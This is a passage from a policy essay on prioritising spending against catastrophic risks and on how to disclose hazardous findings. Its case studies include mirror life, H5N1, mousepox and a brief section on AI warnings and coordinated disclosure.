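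The argument for treating extinction as a special case is that it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Many people don't think failing to create someone harms anyone. But there are other reasons to consider extinction especially bad, such as the loss of every language, science and tradition that earlier generations worked to pass on.

How bad the public considers extinction depends on how researchers ask the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Perhaps most people hadn't thought about the future, or perhaps the prompts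 led them towards an answer.

A similar dispute is over whether the money should go to people who need help now. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowered the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives worldwide on average for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American safety rules, but charity evaluators estimate that mosquito nets and malaria drugs save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who values all living people equally and ignores future ones would fund the nets and drugs first.

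Three points weaken this comparison. Malaria programmes could not absorb $400 billion at that price, and the best parts of the package may be much cheaper than its average. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more likely, the cost would fall to $16,000 a life. Still, the case for spending on catastrophic risks rather than the best global health charities depends much more on valuing future generations, or on finding unusually good projects, than the case for choosing it over ordinary government spending does.

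### What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

Multiplying a huge loss by a doubtful probability gives a doubtful expected loss, and averaging experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pathogens covers any existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median of 0.01% covers only extinction, though this difference matters less for a pandemic than for AI. Suppose a funder ignores it, gives Ord's figure only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise believes the superforecasters. Her estimate should then be the weighted average, about 0.34%. That is 34 times the superforecasters' figure, and nearly all of it comes from Ord's figure, which she thinks is probably wrong.

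Supporters of expected value accept this, because a 10% chance that the danger is severe is itself serious. Critics such as David Thorstad would ask what evidence justifies giving the alarming view a 10% probability. If funders give some weight to every high estimate published, the most extreme one will have the most influence.

One sensible response is to start with projects that are worthwhile under almost any view. Faster outbreak detection qualifies because ordinary pandemics are common enough to justify it. The case for research on controlling AI is less secure because the work is worth little if the sceptics are right, but it is cheap enough that a modest chance they are wrong could justify a good deal of it. Funders can also pay for better estimates. Repeating the laboratory chatbot trial with 2026 models would cost very little compared with the budgets it might influence.

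### Who may decide?

A private donor can act on her own views about the distant future, but a government spends money collected from people who may not share its views. Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming harm, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove a government that did.

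Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to the distant future, because the best measures would already be funded and further spending would achieve less and less. That seems plausible, but they support it only with an argument and have no measurements.

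Willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to what a society should do. Rich people can pay more than poor people, and most people have never thought about how much a refuge is worth to them. Willingness to pay also depends on publicity. If a frightening film doubles what people say they would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe, the measured benefit of prevention doubles too, even if the film is inaccurate. Cost-benefit analysis that relies on what people say they would pay is therefore a poor check on whether public alarm has gone too far.

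National governments also leave out most of the people at risk when they weigh costs and benefits. An American study that counts only Americans, for example, covers about 4% of the world's population. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion project that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. People in countries with no large AI companies have a stronger complaint, because they share the danger but have no vote on the rules.

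### Ranking or portfolio?

Advice about priorities is usually a ranked list, which suggests that all the money should go to the top item. That is often correct for a small donor. In the worked example, before the documentary, someone with $1 million should give it all to risk C, because her gift is too small to make risk B a better choice.

A donor with $100 million should give about $46 million to C, $54 million to B, and nothing to A, although A is the largest risk. She should split the money because, after the first $12.5 million, the next dollar does as much good on B as on C. She needs a portfolio, meaning a set of projects chosen together, and it should change as other people's spending changes.

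A large funder has several reasons to spread her money across different risks. Each project has diminishing returns, and supporting several areas helps her learn which ones work and keeps experts employed in fields where they may suddenly be needed. Investors diversify mainly to avoid losing everything at once, but that reason is weaker for someone trying to save lives, because a chance of saving a million people can be worth more than the certainty of saving a thousand.

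Uncertainty about the risks themselves can also justify a mixed portfolio. Suppose a funder who cares only about AI and pandemics thinks two views are equally likely. On the first, stakes times tractability is 9 for AI and 1 for pandemics. On the second, it is 1 for AI and 3 for pandemics. The averages are 5 and 2, so with logarithmic returns she should aim for about 71% of total spending to go to AI and 29% to pandemics. If she were certain of the first view, she should aim for 90% on AI, compared with 25% if she were certain of the second.

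A committee can also use a portfolio to avoid making a decision. Giving every risk an equal share pleases all its members, but may leave each project too small to be useful. Under the simple rule, equal shares would be right only if every risk had the same product of stakes and tractability. A government could instead give the most promising projects enough to work properly, keep some money for defences that work against several risks, and hold back a reserve to spend when the evidence changes.

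## How can a warning be given so that it helps more than it harms?

Someone who finds a gap in the world's defences has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. She can compare her options with the same kind of arithmetic that a funder uses:

net benefit of a warning = harm prevented by defenders, funders and rules − harm added by misuse − harm added by misdirected money and effort

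Each term is an average over possible outcomes and counts only what the warning changes, so saying nothing scores zero. The terms exclude attacks and reforms that would have happened anyway.

### Two invented warnings

Suppose a researcher discovers that her country would be slow to notice one kind of outbreak, which could kill a million people. She could give a general warning that the country detects outbreaks too slowly and should pay for a faster system, or a specific warning that explains exactly what the present system misses. Lowering the chance of the outbreak by a tenth of a percentage point prevents 1,000 deaths on average. All the numbers in the table are invented.

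| Warning | Deaths prevented by better defences | Deaths added by misuse | Deaths added by misdirected money | Net deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, published now | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Specific, published now | 1,500 | 2,000 | 100 | −600 |
| Specific, told only to the officials who run the system | 1,200 | 50 | 100 | 1,050 |
| Specific, told to the officials now and published after the repair | 1,400 | 150 | 100 | 1,150 |

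Publishing the specific warning at once helps defenders more than the general warning does, but it helps attackers so much that saying nothing would be better. The researcher gets the best result in the table by giving the details to the officials first and publishing them after the repair, because other countries can then check their own systems.

A private warning helps only if the officials who receive it act on it, and they may not. Managers overruled the engineers who warned them privately against launching *Challenger*. If officials ignore a warning, it saves nobody and misdirects no money, but a leak could still kill 50 people on average. On these numbers, the general warning to the public is better than the private one if the chance that officials will do nothing is more than about one in three.

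The tone of a warning also matters. Newspapers might turn the general warning into a panic about one disease, and the government might take money from other health programmes to pay for a vaccine. If diverting that money caused 1,100 deaths instead of 200, the general warning would do more harm than good, even though an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

Nobody will have figures this neat, but the exercise is still useful because it shows which guess the decision depends on. The researcher may be able to check that guess with a phone call.

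### Deciding before the work is done

Lewis and colleagues object to treating decisions about disclosure as a choice between openness and secrecy, because either can backfire. They advise scientists to anticipate hazards before starting the work. Once a result exists, several people know it and a journal may already have it, so trying to keep it secret can itself become news, as happened with H5N1.

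They suggest some signs of danger to look for in advance. A result is more hazardous if it lets people do much more harm than they could with what is already available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information that can make up for something attackers lack deserves extra care. And a result that is fairly safe today may become dangerous when the technology needed to use it gets cheap.

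Lewis and colleagues also want researchers to describe how much the information would help each kind of actor, good or bad. For toxin H, the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon that would have taken considerable skill to make, so they lean towards at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst plausible outcome was a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, and the mousepox paper gave an attacker more of what he would need. They think "raising the alarm" may need a stronger justification in such a case, though they don't conclude that the Australians should have kept quiet.

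Their remaining principle is to disclose information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. A scientist can check who is asking for her data before she shares it. She can publish a result without pointing out how someone might misuse it, or write in terms that only specialists understand, although this may also lose officials who might have acted on it. Sometimes every option carries a risk. Publishing the H5N1 results could help a bioterrorist, while withholding them would make it harder to watch for a natural pandemic.

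Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who followed only that rule would almost always stay silent. But Lewis and colleagues also think anything that clarifies the danger is very valuable, which is a good reason to show the work to somebody.

### Twenty people with the same secret

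The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people share a secret. Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each researcher who knows of it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If only one researcher knows of it, the chance of publication is 5%. If twenty know of it and judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if none of them is malicious or unusually careless.

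A researcher who has decided to publish should therefore ask why the others have decided not to. The usual remedy is to consult them first and not publish if most object. In this example, the chance that a majority would wrongly favour publication is practically zero.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do good and each of the twenty has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is again a 64% chance that somebody blocks it.

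Real judgements aren't independent. Twenty virologists who trained in the same few laboratories may all miss the same risk, so it helps to consult people from other fields. Esvelt did this before he and his colleagues described gene drive, a way of spreading engineered changes through a wild population. The experts they consulted agreed that gene drive would be difficult to misuse, partly because it works slowly and is easy to detect, and that the public deserved an early say, so the group published.

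Esvelt would like scientists to show reviewers their plans for the riskiest virus experiments, in confidence, before anyone carries them out. He thinks that if other experts had known about the controversial experiment he criticised, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. The main obstacle is that scientists hide their plans because they fear a rival will do the work first.

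### Turning the advice into a form

The Meselson Center, a RAND group that works on biological threats, has tried to establish a routine for deciding what it should publish. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the procedure. While drafting a proposal, the lead researcher spends up to half an hour on a form about what hazardous information the project might produce, who might exploit it, and what good the world would lose without it. The team normally completes a longer form within eight weeks of starting work. It repeats both forms before publishing, in case something unexpected has turned up.

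On the longer form, the team scores the likelihood and severity of harm, each from 1 to 5. The two scores place the project on a grid, which managers use to choose a response. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity may go ahead, but the team should publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. Managers can stop a project in extreme cases. They can also call in a review board that includes outside experts, but the centre makes the final decision.

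The grid works worst for the largest catastrophes. Its designers warn that it can give a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance the same score. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, those chances mean 100,000 and 10 million expected deaths. The designers suggest calculating the expected harm directly when an event is very unlikely but very severe.

The procedure also relies on researchers to notice the hazard. Someone who ticks "no" on the first question skips the remaining questions about harm, and the Australian mousepox team, who were trying to control mice, might well have ticked "no". The final check would probably have caught the problem, but only after the team had produced the result. The designers tried the procedure on invented scenarios and some of RAND's own projects, which doesn't show whether it leads to better decisions elsewhere.

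### What specialists say anonymously

In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, eleven biosecurity experts explain how they handle hazardous information. One would disclose it publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who matter, and doesn't think biosecurity should ever be a mass movement. This expert points out that in the early 1940s, even the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets.

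Another expert thought that excessive caution was now a much bigger problem than carelessness. This expert said that a few people had used fears about hazardous information to gain a great deal of power, and that they made too many mistakes on subjects others could check to deserve that much trust.

A more practical complaint was that governments share only some of the sequences they consider dangerous with the companies that screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Because of this secrecy, the companies may not recognise a dangerous order.

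The expert who made this complaint worried more about exciting stories than about facts. Someone who hears that one person in a garage could kill a billion people may want to try it, whereas a truthful account of the expense, the obstacles and the likelihood of arrest would discourage them. This fits al-Zawahiri's message, in which he attributed al-Qaeda's interest in germ weapons to repeated claims that they were easy to make.

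80,000 Hours chose these eleven people, so their answers can't tell us how common each view is. Their practical advice differs less than their attitudes do. Nobody who favoured openness wanted to publish recipes, and the most cautious expert still wanted to brief policymakers. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many dangerous people would act on a new idea, and one expert admitted they had no good numbers for that.

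### The warning about mirror life

On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things could also exist in mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right, and a mirror organism would consist of these reversed molecules. Nobody has made one. According to Stanford University (2024), where four of the researchers worked, the group feared untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems.

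A 1992 letter in *Science*, which Smith (2025) quoted in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, urged anyone who wanted to make mirror life to think hard about the danger first, but few people did. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that nobody in the room specialized in immunology or infectious disease.

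The researchers discussed the danger of mirror life privately for almost three years. In February 2022 Esvelt, whom Coefficient Giving was paying to study biological risks, described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who couldn't reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the danger. One member, Kate Adamala, had shared a grant to explore mirror-life technologies, and she became convinced that the risk was real.

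Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. They also reached the Chinese government indirectly.

In the 299-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria* that accompanied the article, the researchers acknowledged that they were drawing attention to a danger and that this isn't always the best approach. They published anyway, partly because well-meaning scientists who didn't know of the danger would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected.

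The researchers also thought publicity would do little to help a malicious group in the near future, because making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. A warning could keep legitimate funders and laboratories from unwittingly helping such a group, and it was best given while the technical barriers were still high.

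This reasoning is persuasive because the people most likely to cause the harm would have wanted to stop if they understood the danger. The danger was also distant enough to allow three years of consultation, which would have been far too long if a laboratory had been six months from success.

### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on research that might lead to new medicines. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas doubts that mirror organisms would be a threat even if someone made them, and ranked the danger "about position 382 on my list". Other critics point to signs that the immune system might cope better than the warning suggests.

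The argument is hard to settle because the most direct test would be to make the organism. Esvelt says nobody has seriously challenged the case for danger, and no economic benefit justifies gambling with humanity's future. But Coefficient Giving supported his research, the report and much of the work that followed, so independent criticism is especially valuable. On the other hand, some of the scientists who signed the warning were giving up a goal of their own.

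Even people who accept the danger disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop before developing a component that she thinks would make the remaining steps fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop it because it could help manufacture drugs.

### What followed

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates work on the risk from mirror life, won support from Coefficient Giving, three other foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. People at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's national research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, while UNESCO's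 bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.

Two American universities hosted another meeting with support from the fund and a US government grant, and more than 125 people attended. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), attendees discussed how rules and safety could keep up with the science rather than whether anyone should ever do the work. In March 2026, a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general published a brief on the danger.

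RAND then proposed a strategy for the United States. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that secrecy is neither feasible nor wise, because the materials and skills are available around the world and openness helps rivals trust each other. RAND wants the United States to start with China. In November 2026, RAND also published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), which explains the basic facts and estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

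In an article for Think Global Health, some of the people behind the warning wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. If they are right, this is a remarkable success. But RAND's summary mentions laboratories that have said they aim to build a working mirror cell, and it does not make clear whether they still do. Most of the restrictions are also voluntary, and Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than people might expect.

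The publicity doesn't seem to have drawn many people away from other work. James Smith, who directs the fund, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that a newcomer might become their country's expert on mirror-life policy within a few weeks or months. There is no public sign that a hostile group has taken up the idea, though such a group would be unlikely to announce it.

Private briefings alone might have achieved some of this, since several funders heard the warning before it was public. But the organisers couldn't have briefed every student who might choose mirror life as a research project in 2035.

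### Warnings about AI

Lewis and colleagues wrote about biology, but their rule about sophisticated actors suggests a different balance of benefit and harm for warnings about AI. The people most likely to lose control of a very capable AI system work for a few companies and governments, and some of their leaders have talked about the danger for years, so they would learn almost nothing new from a general warning. Employees, customers and voters may learn a good deal, and they have power over the companies that they don't have over a terrorist cell, because they can resign, take their business elsewhere or elect legislators who will require audits.

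Keeping quiet about the general danger from AI would now protect very little. The larger worry is probably that a warning will misdirect effort, including by tempting people to race. A general warning was riskier around 2010, when it could still help persuade a founder or rich investor to enter the AI business.

Details about AI can still be dangerous, because some of the millions of people who use chatbots would misuse instructions for getting around the safeguards. Software-security researchers often handle similar flaws by telling the company first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, and this deadline makes the private warning harder to ignore.

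This should work for a flaw that an AI company can correct quickly, but less well for a gap in a country's defences against disease, which may take years to close. A test that shows how AI could help someone make a biological weapon needs as much caution as any other biological finding, even if an AI company paid for it.

### Choosing the words

The people who warned about mirror life were open about what they didn't know. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said they lacked the information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. Such admissions may lose less of the audience than campaigners fear. In experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range around a number reduced people's trust in it only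 slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it more. The numbers concerned subjects such as unemployment, so frightened readers might react differently, but the result is a reason to write "between 1% and 5%" instead of "possibly".

Better evidence supports including a concrete action, because fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included a statement that people could do something useful. The mirror-life warning included a request that scientists not create one kind of organism and that funders not pay for it. Both groups could agree to this immediately without giving up much, but a worried parent with no such research to stop could not have acted on it.

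The case for comparing a danger with others is based more on reasoning than on experiments. A funder who hears only that a danger is "catastrophic" can't tell whether her next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. Campaigners may be reluctant to make an honest comparison, since it could send the money to another cause.

Broad comparisons are also fairly safe to publish, because an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that pandemics deserve more money than asteroids.
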